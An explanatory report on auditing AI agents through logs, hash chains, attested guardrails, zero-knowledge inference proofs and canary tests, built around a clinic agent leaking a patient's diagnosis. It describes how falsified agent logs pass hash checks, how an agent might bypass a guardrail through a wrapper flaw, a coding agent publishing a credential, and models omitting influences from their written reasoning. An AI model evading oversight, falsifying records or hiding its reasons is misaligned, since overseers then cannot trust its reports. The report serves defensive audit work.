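| BotShare | Sharing the agent with other users | Logged | No fault reported |
| BotPublish | Publishing a new version | Logged | No fault reported |

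The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks of Datadog's report, rated it "Important" and fixed it by 5 October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January. After that, one of the two missing events was logged some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

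The original gap is well established, because both companies observed it. The evidence for the regression comes mainly from Datadog, with some support from a user's post on Microsoft's forum. sachinajjaplar (2026) reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing* that changing an agent's authentication produced an event named for an icon update. If this happened in Datadog's tests, the log may have held a record under the wrong name. Microsoft also says that one action can trigger several events. A tester should therefore read every event logged during the test, as well as search for the expected name.

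Intermittent faults require repeated tests. If a system logs an event only half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. A tester would need about 300 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of such events. This follows from the same 3/n rule that applies to clean transcripts.

The missing App Insights event was especially serious because it records a change to logging. Without it, an auditor might notice that an agent's conversation records had stopped but not learn who had stopped them. Restoring the event in October didn't recreate September's entries, so finding no authentication changes in that month's log is almost no evidence that nobody made any. Sign-in records can help identify who used Copilot Studio, but not what they changed.

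The documentation can be wrong too. Datadog reported a fifth event as missing, and Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and updated the documentation. In a separate case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot's records of file access were incomplete until a fix in August 2025, and Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers.

### How a hash chain detects changes

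Coverage tests don't show whether someone edited an entry later. Tamper-evident logging can reveal such edits by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work by hand. In this toy version, a number stands for each entry's text. The program multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 1 as the previous hash.

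| Entry | Content | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Reyes's request | 25 | 1 | 7 × 1 + 25 = 32 | 32 |
| 2 | The email to the insurer, with the diagnosis | 40 | 32 | 7 × 32 + 40 = 264 | 64 |
| 3 | The agent's reply to the patient | 11 | 64 | 7 × 64 + 11 = 459 | 59 |

Suppose someone removes the diagnosis from entry 2, which changes its number to 43. The calculation now gives 267, so the hash should be 67, but the log still has 64. If the person also corrects that hash, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 64 as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a mismatch, and the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3.

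*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, stores a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and the entry's own hash with each log entry. Its checking program recalculates the chain of hashes from the start and reports the first break and whether it comes from a gap in the sequence, a wrong previous hash or altered content.

A chain on its own has two weaknesses. Someone who can edit the whole log can recalculate every later hash. In the toy example, the last hash would become 7 × 67 + 11 = 480, or 80, and the altered log would pass the check. The log would also pass if someone deleted entry 3, because no later entry depends on it.

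### Signed checkpoints and separate storage

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, usually with the number of entries and the time. Suppose the clinic sends "3 entries, last hash 59" to an outside service at 09:15. Neither an altered chain that ends in 80 nor a chain shortened to two entries would match that checkpoint.

The clinic can sign the checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. But an administrator who controls the private key can also sign a new checkpoint for an altered log, so another party has to hold the original checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. If the operator runs such a log itself, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

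Checkpoints protect only the entries written before them. With hourly checkpoints, someone could alter up to an hour of recent entries without contradicting the last checkpoint. Signing an old log offers even less protection because, as Nian and colleagues note, a signature added today can't show that nobody changed the log yesterday.

A hash chain can reveal that an entry has changed, but it can't restore the original text. The clinic needs a second copy to do that, preferably in a store that the agent's administrators don't run. *aiAuthZ* recommends keeping the latest hash in storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

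Permanent storage can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, each row's hash covers a hash of the content rather than the encrypted content. The system can therefore erase the content after the retention period, keep the row and still verify the chain. It also adds an entry for the erasure. This removes most of the conflict, although someone could guess a short diagnosis from its plain hash as easily as a patient number.

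### Events that nobody wrote down

Suppose the clinic's agent had sent a second email and the application had not logged it. The log would still contain entries 1, 2 and 3, the last hash would still be 59, and the checkpoint would match. The software numbers entries as it writes them, so an unlogged event leaves no gap in the numbering.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the application falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs, the application left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

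Zhao proves the general limit by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so any check based only on the log must give the same result for both, which means it can't reliably confirm that a person approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the same entries produce the same hashes.

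A claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email that definitely came from the agent disproves it if the approval log is complete and contains no approval for that email. Confirming the claim requires independent evidence that would have revealed any other email the agent sent.

Reading a log carefully is a poor way to tell whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked language models whether someone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but 42% of the clean ones.

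A second log that the application couldn't edit worked much better. It recorded the traffic between the application and the model, as well as the processes started and files changed on the computer. A program then compared this log with the application's record. Anything found only in the second log had been omitted from the application's record, and anything found only in the application's record had been invented or changed. Using rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records.

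The second log was still incomplete. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the traffic log doesn't contain it, and the process log holds only a code for success or failure. One of the two undetected alterations was to a last tool result. The tests also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

### Estimating what no log recorded

If two logs are both incomplete, their overlap can give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose 1,710 of the clinic's emails appear in both the agent's log and the mail archive, 190 appear only in the log and 90 only in the archive. The estimated number missing from both is:

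190 × 90 / 1,710 = 10

The archive holds 1,710 of the log's 1,900 emails, or 90%. It also holds 90 emails that are missing from the log. If the archive also holds 90% of all the emails missing from the log, then the log is missing 100 emails, and 10 of them are in neither place.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while interrupting the software that forwarded the logs. Each run combined 24 sessions and had more than 300 actions. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no log. The 95% interval around the estimate contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate to 90%.

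The result depended on a record of the data's final state that the interruptions didn't affect. With only the two forwarded logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost many of the same actions, so their overlap made them look more complete than they were.

The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. The clinic could have this problem if its log and archive both tended to drop long emails. Even an accurate estimate that 10 emails are missing wouldn't show whether any contained a diagnosis.

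### The five dimensions in "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues combine these problems in a framework with five dimensions. They argue that an auditor needs all five to reach a defensible verdict:

| Dimension | The auditor's question | A failure at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has the email call but not the text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier draft that the filter blocked |
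| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | No field holds the filter's decision |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the subagent that sent the email, but not the agent that asked for it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

The integrity grade is 0 for no protection, 1 for an append-only log, 2 for a hash chain and 3 for signed records. Given the experiments with aider, an auditor shouldn't treat a grade of 3 as evidence that the log is complete. Completeness falls under the first two dimensions.

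*Auditable Agents* supports the framework with three sets of results. In the first, a program called Agent Audit searched the source code of six open-source agent projects for security flaws without running them. It reported 617 findings and classified 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These security findings are only indirect evidence about logs. Some may be false alarms, since only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plugins, so the rate may not apply to the other projects.

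The second set tested whether better records would slow agents down. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible unless a call has to wait for a person.

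Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, with one tool call per run, it would wrongly flag about 480 calls a quarter across the clinic's 40,000 runs. Its records cover only the calls that pass through it, so any tool the agent can reach by another route needs a separate check.

The third set examined what an auditor can recover without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* describes the design, in which each agent has a secret key that slightly changes which words it tends to choose. An auditor with all the keys moves through the text in short sections, scores each section against every key and looks for places where the best match changes. In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent.

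A harder test used conversations in which people had already identified the agent that caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names and asked a language model to find the one responsible. Depending on how it searched, the model was right in 0% to 4% of cases without the hidden signals and 22% to 24% with them. With the names left in and no hidden signals, it was right in 35% to 54% of cases.

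The same research group built the tools behind all three sets of results and has not yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system. The recovery method also works only if the agents used their keys when they wrote the text, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. If the clinic lost its logs but still had the email to the insurer, the method might identify which agent wrote "epilepsy follow-up", but it couldn't show whether the output filter had examined the email.

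## Can an outsider verify a guardrail without trusting the operator?

Ana Reyes's insurer may want to know whether the clinic's output filter checks every email. The clinic can send its policy, its settings and its verdict records, but all this evidence comes from the clinic. A hash chain could reveal that someone edited the verdicts later, but not that the software had fabricated them. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to receipts signed by model providers for the same reason, calling a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

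Operators sometimes fail to keep their promises. Many model providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep customers' data. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this promise. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention option.

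### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Whoever administers a computer can normally read and change the programs running on it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read or alter what is inside.

Isolation alone doesn't help outsiders, because they can't look inside either. Remote attestation gives them evidence of what is there:

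1. The operator loads a program into the enclave, and the hardware calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
2. The program runs and gives the hardware some data to include in the attestation, such as a hash of its output.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and this data. It uses a key that the operator can't read, and a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider vouches for the key.
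4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with one calculated from the program's published code.

The clinic could still run a different program, but the measurement wouldn't match. The clinic couldn't write the expected measurement into the document because it doesn't have the key.

The measurement describes the program at launch, so it wouldn't reveal an attacker who took control later through a flaw in the code. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the vendor. The outsider therefore has to trust the hardware vendor instead of the operator. If a cloud provider attests to a guardrail it sells, the outsider has to trust the operator again.

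### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show that a guardrail ran. It considers a developer who offers a private agent and claims to run a public guardrail on it, but skips, misconfigures or alters the guardrail.

The developer first publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The wrapper starts inside the enclave, and the hardware measures it. The developer loads the agent, including its confidential instructions, only after this measurement. The measurement therefore covers the guardrail but not the agent, and an outsider can calculate the expected measurement without seeing the agent. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls through the guardrail.

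When the agent produces a response r to an input x, the wrapper calculates:

d = Hash(x, r)

The hardware then signs a document containing d and the measurement m. The measurement identifies the wrapper, whose public code shows that it calculates d from the real input and the response that went through the guardrail. The value d ties the document to that exact text. The user can check all this offline, without contacting the developer. Jin and colleagues simulated an attack on each part:

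| The user's check | Simulated attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement matches the published code | Change a line of the guardrail | 10 of 10 |
| The signature is valid | Change a byte of the signed document | 100 of 100 |
| The hash matches the input and response | Change the response | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the checks work as designed, but that is expected, since hashes and signatures should catch any such change. The tests didn't include attacks that target the hardware or exploit flaws in the wrapper.

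The clinic would need to adapt the method, because its agent leaked the diagnosis in an email, not in its reply to the patient. The hash would have to cover the text and recipient of each email. The insurer could then check the proof on arrival. A regulator would need a copy of the email to check the proof.

### The OpenClaw test

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Inside the enclave, a small server was the only route from the agent to a language model. It intercepted inputs, tool calls and outputs, applied the guardrail, and forwarded the agent's requests to GPT-5.1. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could type a command to get the signed document. The server attached the document directly so that the model could not make one up.

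The Telegram version left the user's question out of the hash, so a signed "No" proved that the answer had gone through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. Without a check on when the hardware signed the document, a dishonest developer could also attach an old answer to a new question.

Part of the guardrail ran outside the enclave too. For content safety, the wrapper sent text through OpenRouter to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The attestation proved that the wrapper contained the code to make this call, but not that the outside service ran Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether they trust such services. Running the safety model inside an enclave would solve this problem but require a more powerful machine.

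The enclave made each task slower:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, but the four increases in the table average 30%. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and the user's check took about 0.005 seconds. In the content-safety test, the total delay was about one second per exchange, which would hardly matter for an email.

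The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that would have been enough without the enclave. An enclave needs more memory because it has to hold the guardrail's entire software, including a Linux kernel. The ratio is large, but the amounts are small, at about $140 a month against $8. The ratio would be lower for a company whose agent already needs a large machine.

### What a valid proof leaves open

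A valid proof, like an ordinary verdict record, doesn't show that the guardrail's decision was right. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Newer guardrails may do better, but any unsafe message they miss would still come with a valid proof.

A dishonest developer could also undermine an intact guardrail. The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can calculate the measurement, but this lets the developer study the code for weaknesses. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which might bypass the guardrail through a flaw in the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as written instructions, not as code that can run. They recommend that users insist on a guardrail that experts consider best practice, since most users can't judge the code themselves. They also warn developers not to advertise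 the proof as proof of safety.

Responses that bypass the enclave have no proof. If the clinic ran a second copy of its agent outside the enclave to handle a nightly batch of emails, the first copy's proofs would all still be valid. The insurer could protect itself by rejecting any email without a proof. A regulator who received only a folder of valid proofs would have to match them against the mail server's record to find emails without one, as with ordinary verdicts.

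The proof also doesn't show whether the agent had permission to act. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that an organisation must verify not only the hardware but also which tools and data an agent may use. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. At the clinic, such a limit might allow emails only to the insurer named in the patient's record. The email about Ana Reyes would have passed despite its wrong contents, because it went to the right insurer.

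### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem such proofs address in inference (running a trained model): a user can't tell whether a reply came from the advertised model or from one that a routing service secretly substituted to save money.

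The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. This fingerprint, called a commitment, prevents the provider from changing the weights later. For each reply, the provider then proves that the committed model produces that reply from the given input.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a verifier can check a model's calculations without redoing them. The prover writes the calculations as equations, many of which are very long sums. The verifier checks these sums with a procedure called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover has to answer with a short formula that fits its earlier answers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2^30 terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. A prover that started with a false total would almost certainly contradict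 itself.

The proof takes much more computation to produce than to check, though the computation required has fallen quickly. The table compares zkLLM, a system from 2024, with two from November 2026. Each proving rate is for a single graphics processor, but the processors, models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Cost relative to inference |
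|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | about 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | not given |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | about 110 | 19 MB | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable | 32 billion | about 44 | 141 MB | 41 to 50 times |

Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

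Checking only a random sample of the computation takes far less time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover's commitment to one run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Sampling is good at catching large, repeated cheating, but it can miss small deviations. With the default settings of Song's system, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass, so the system would be a poor safeguard against a change of two words in an email.

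A proof about the agent's model also does not cover a separate filter. Song explicitly excludes external classifiers from the proof unless the provider commits to them as models in their own right. The clinic could therefore apply the proof to its filter instead of its agent, if the filter is a language model. At Sable's price, proving one check for each of the clinic's 2,000 outside emails would cost about $128 a quarter. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of a reply, according to Solberg, but that could be enough for a filter that answers in a single word.

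Such a proof would show that the committed filter returned "allow" for this text, but not that the mail software waited for the verdict or would have held the email back after a "block". An enclave can cover that step if the measured program includes the software that holds back the email.

The clinic would also have to run the version of the filter that the proof covers. Sable works on a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the clinic would need to measure the filter's recall again. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. A proof that covers several requests exposes all their prompts to whoever checks it, and the clinic's prompts would be emails about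 patients.

### An independent auditor

An auditor with access to the configuration and logs can check things that neither kind of proof covers. The auditor can list the routes, compare verdicts with the mail server's record, find out who switched a filter off, and test the filter on labelled emails. The operator can keep its agent's instructions private by showing them only to the auditor, under a confidentiality agreement.

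Jin and colleagues reject this option for agents that operate across many platforms, because no single auditor has everyone's trust. They also consider it unrealistic to make developers run their agents openly for public audits. The objection is reasonable for an anonymous developer's bot on Telegram but weaker for a clinic, which already answers to a data protection authority or health department and has a contract with the insurer.

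An auditor depends on what the operator provides, so an operator who hides a log store can mislead an auditor as easily as a customer, at least until an outside record contradicts the operator. Preparing for an outside review can still expose gaps, as when Anthropic found a missed set of transcripts while assembling files for METR. An audit also covers only a past period. An audit of March can't show whether a filter still works in April, whereas an attestation comes with each response.

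| Question | Attested guardrail | Zero-knowledge proof | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the published guardrail check this email? | Yes, if all of it ran in the enclave | Yes, for a filter that is a committed model | Probably, if the verdict records are genuine |
| Which model wrote the email? | Only if the model also ran in an enclave | Yes | Probably, from configuration and bills |
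| Did every email go through the guardrail? | No | No | Partly, by comparison with other records |
| Does the guardrail catch leaks? | No | No | Yes, as far as the test examples are realistic |
| Whom must the outsider trust? | The hardware's maker or cloud provider | The proof system and its software | The auditor, and the operator's disclosures |

The clinic could combine an audit with attestation. An auditor would test one version of the filter and publish its recall together with its measurement. Each later attestation would show that the tested version had checked a particular email. The filter's code could stay secret if outsiders trusted the auditor to calculate the measurement.

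### What is available today

As of early December 2026, no major agent service appears to give customers proof with each response that a guardrail ran. Large cloud providers already rent out enclaves, the hardware needed to do this. Jin and colleagues have released their code, but their Telegram bot was only a demonstration.

The closest commercial product may be Model Vault from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Model Vault uses isolated hardware to hide customers' data from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. These measures address leaks through the hosting service, but a customer's agent could still send a diagnosis to the wrong person.

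Proofs of inference are further from everyday use. Anthropic has released FlashProve as a prototype and calls it "intermediate progress", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August, labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. For now, an insurer that wants evidence about the clinic's filter would probably need a contract that gives it the right to an independent audit.

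## What can an audit miss even when the log is complete?

Suppose the clinic's log contains every message, tool call and filter verdict, and nobody has altered it. It still covers only the clinic's own systems. When the agent sends Ana Reyes's record to a language model that another company hosts, the clinic can log the request and the answer, but not who else read the request on the way.

### Planting secrets to trace leaks

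In 2026 the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company planted canaries in about two million prompts. A canary is a unique item with no legitimate use, so any use of it shows that someone or something has read the text containing it. According to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026), the prompts went out between July and November. They contained web links and credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts.

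Each secret appeared in only one request. An invented test with four requests shows why this matters:

| Secret | Router | Host of the model | Did anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | A | X | Yes |
| Key 2 | A | Y | No |
| Key 3 | B | X | Yes |
| Key 4 | B | Y | No |

Each of the four requests carried a different key, so the tester can tell that the first and third leaked. With a shared key, the tester would know only that at least one had leaked. Key 1 alone would show which route leaked but not which company was responsible, because router A and host X both handled the request. Key 3 also leaked, and its request reached host X through a different router, so host X is the more likely source.

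Dragos could link each use of a secret to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. It also mapped about 2,000 routes. Its requests included an image link that revealed the address of any system that opened it. Slightly malformed requests exposed more of the chain, because each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own. Even so, several hundred routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

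*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, an attacker stole a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider in late October. The attacker tried some of them within hours, searched the accounts for files and passwords, and tried to add new users. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

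Other leaks happened without a break-in, on a marketplace that sold access to models at the lowest price. Some sellers there recorded the prompts and used what they found. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. A router had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

A Chinese AI laboratory opened planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. For prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two thirds. Dragos's post didn't name the laboratory, but *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax.

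A customer whose prompts took one of these routes could have had a perfect log of its own requests and answers. At most, an auditor might have noticed a side effect. One marketplace seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. If the seller charged for them, the bill would have listed more input than the customer's log contained.

### What a canary can't settle

A canary that nobody uses doesn't prove that a route is safe. It raises an alarm only if someone copies the request and then uses the secret where the tester can see it. If a share c of requests is copied, and a thief uses each stolen secret with probability u, the chance that n canaries all stay silent is:

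(1 − c × u)^n

Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's traffic and tries one in ten of the stolen keys. With 1,000 canary keys, the chance that the thief tries none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they usually aren't. For example, an intruder who arrives on Tuesday can't steal canaries that passed through on Monday unless the provider kept a copy. A thief who wants medical records may also ignore cloud keys, in which case no number of canaries would help.

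The tester also has to wait long enough. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that OpenRouter warned its users about MiniMax's models because something had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests. A tester who stopped watching after a day would have recorded no activity on those routes.

A link that someone opens is also ambiguous, because the visitor may not be an intruder. On 24 November, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax acknowledged that some of these requests were marked for zero data retention, but found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. If this is correct, the visits broke a privacy promise even though no intruder was involved.

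One incident is harder to explain by automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt to the laboratory, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. Based on MiniMax's account, an employee may instead have found the link in the security log while looking into Dragos's complaint. The canary can't show which happened, because the same link appears in both the stored prompt and the security log. A separate password elsewhere in the prompt could have helped if someone had used it.

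Keys are better evidence than links, though a single test of a key isn't conclusive either. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 working credentials in public datasets. Finding out which ones worked presumably meant trying them, so a well-meaning scanner may also try a canary key. Attempts to add new users to the account, as in the largest breach, are much harder to explain innocently.

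Organisations can plant their own canaries. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of a risk framework for AI in finance, recommends adding them to data sent to hosted models. At the clinic, a canary could be a fictional patient with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message from a stranger to that address would mean the record had leaked.

If the clinic keeps transcripts, the canary in the request is also in its log, so a thief could find it in either place. A reviewer who clicks the canary link while reading the transcript would set off a false alarm. The clinic can avoid both problems by replacing the canary with a hash before storing the transcript.

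Even then, the test applies to the route and not to Reyes. Nobody receives an alert when a stranger reads "epilepsy follow-up".

### What happens after the last entry

The clinic's record of the email to the insurer ends with the mail server accepting it. A claims clerk may have deleted the diagnosis, copied it into Reyes's file or forwarded it to a colleague who sets premiums. The clinic's log would be identical in all three cases, although the harm to Reyes would differ greatly. The clinic could learn which of these happened only from the insurer's records or from Reyes.

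The same limit applied to Matt Robb's keyboard sale and the false police tip. Muse's log couldn't show that a stranger was standing outside Robb's home, and only the police website's records could show what happened to Claude's tip. To assess harm, an auditor therefore needs to ask the recipient, and should record the harm as unknown if the recipient doesn't answer.

Recipients can also use data long after an audit ends. One large American provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after Dragos included it in a single search request. Even if the clinic confirmed that the insurer had deleted the email in April, it would not know whether anyone had copied it in March.

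### Reasons the model doesn't write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a complete transcript may include it. This reasoning can leave out something that changed the model's decision, so reviewers who look there for the cause of a leak may not find it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

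Both models are old, and questions with planted hints differ greatly from an agent's ordinary work, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But the researchers could detect the omission only because they also had each model's answer without the hint, which an auditor with one transcript lacks. Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5 led to a similar conclusion in an agent, since the model's belief that it was in a simulation explained little of what it did.

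Suppose the clinic's agent wrote, "The insurer will need the reason for the visit," before it sent the email. That may be why it included the diagnosis, or it may have copied the appointment line from the database with the reason for the visit attached. If the clinic believes the written reason, it will probably add an instruction about what insurers need, and the leaks may continue. The clinic could test the second explanation by rerunning the request on a fictional patient, with the diagnosis moved to a separate field. Either way, the clinic knows the email leaked a diagnosis, because the email itself is in the log.

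### When the provider keeps nothing

Zero data retention protects patients because the provider keeps no copy for anyone to steal or misuse. But a provider that keeps this promise also has nothing to show an auditor, and once the clinic deletes its own transcripts, no copy is left to check.

The promise also doesn't cover requests while the provider is processing them. In November 2026 an intruder broke into a server belonging to NEAR AI, a company that hosts models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. If the clinic's provider had a similar break-in and stored no requests, it could tell the clinic when the intruder had access, but probably not whether Reyes's record was processed during that time. The clinic would have to find the requests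 from that period in its own log and treat them all as exposed.

Together AI, another hosting company, had the opposite problem. It had kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that one of the company's AI coding agents published a credential on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and an outsider used it to download the samples. Keeping the samples let Together AI name the three models involved and the four main dates, but it also left customers' prompts available to download.

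MiniMax deleted the links from its security log after the complaints. Customers who had asked for zero retention were entitled to expect this. But those entries might have helped an outside investigator check MiniMax's statement that the log had contained only links.

A logged privacy setting shows what the customer asked for, but not whether the request was handled that way. One reason is that such a setting, as McDaniel (2026) argues in *Dragos Canary Study*, binds only the first company to receive the request. The settings are also easy to confuse. OpenRouter lets customers restrict a request to zero-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data, but turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on customers' data, not those that only store it. An auditor should therefore check the setting on each logged request and not rely on a note that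 "privacy is on".

Losing zero-retention status doesn't prove a violation either. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says some of the 125 endpoints lost it only as a precaution. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Such tests could give customers some evidence independent of the provider, though any canary test has limits.

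### The audit's own privacy cost

A review lets more people read the logged conversations, including any personal data in them. In the earlier example of a judge model searching for rare violations, people who checked every flag would read about 56 conversations without a violation for each one that had one. Adding a second judge cut this to about three, but the two judges together missed more violations. Much of this exposure therefore depends on the judge's precision, and reducing it can leave some leaks undetected.

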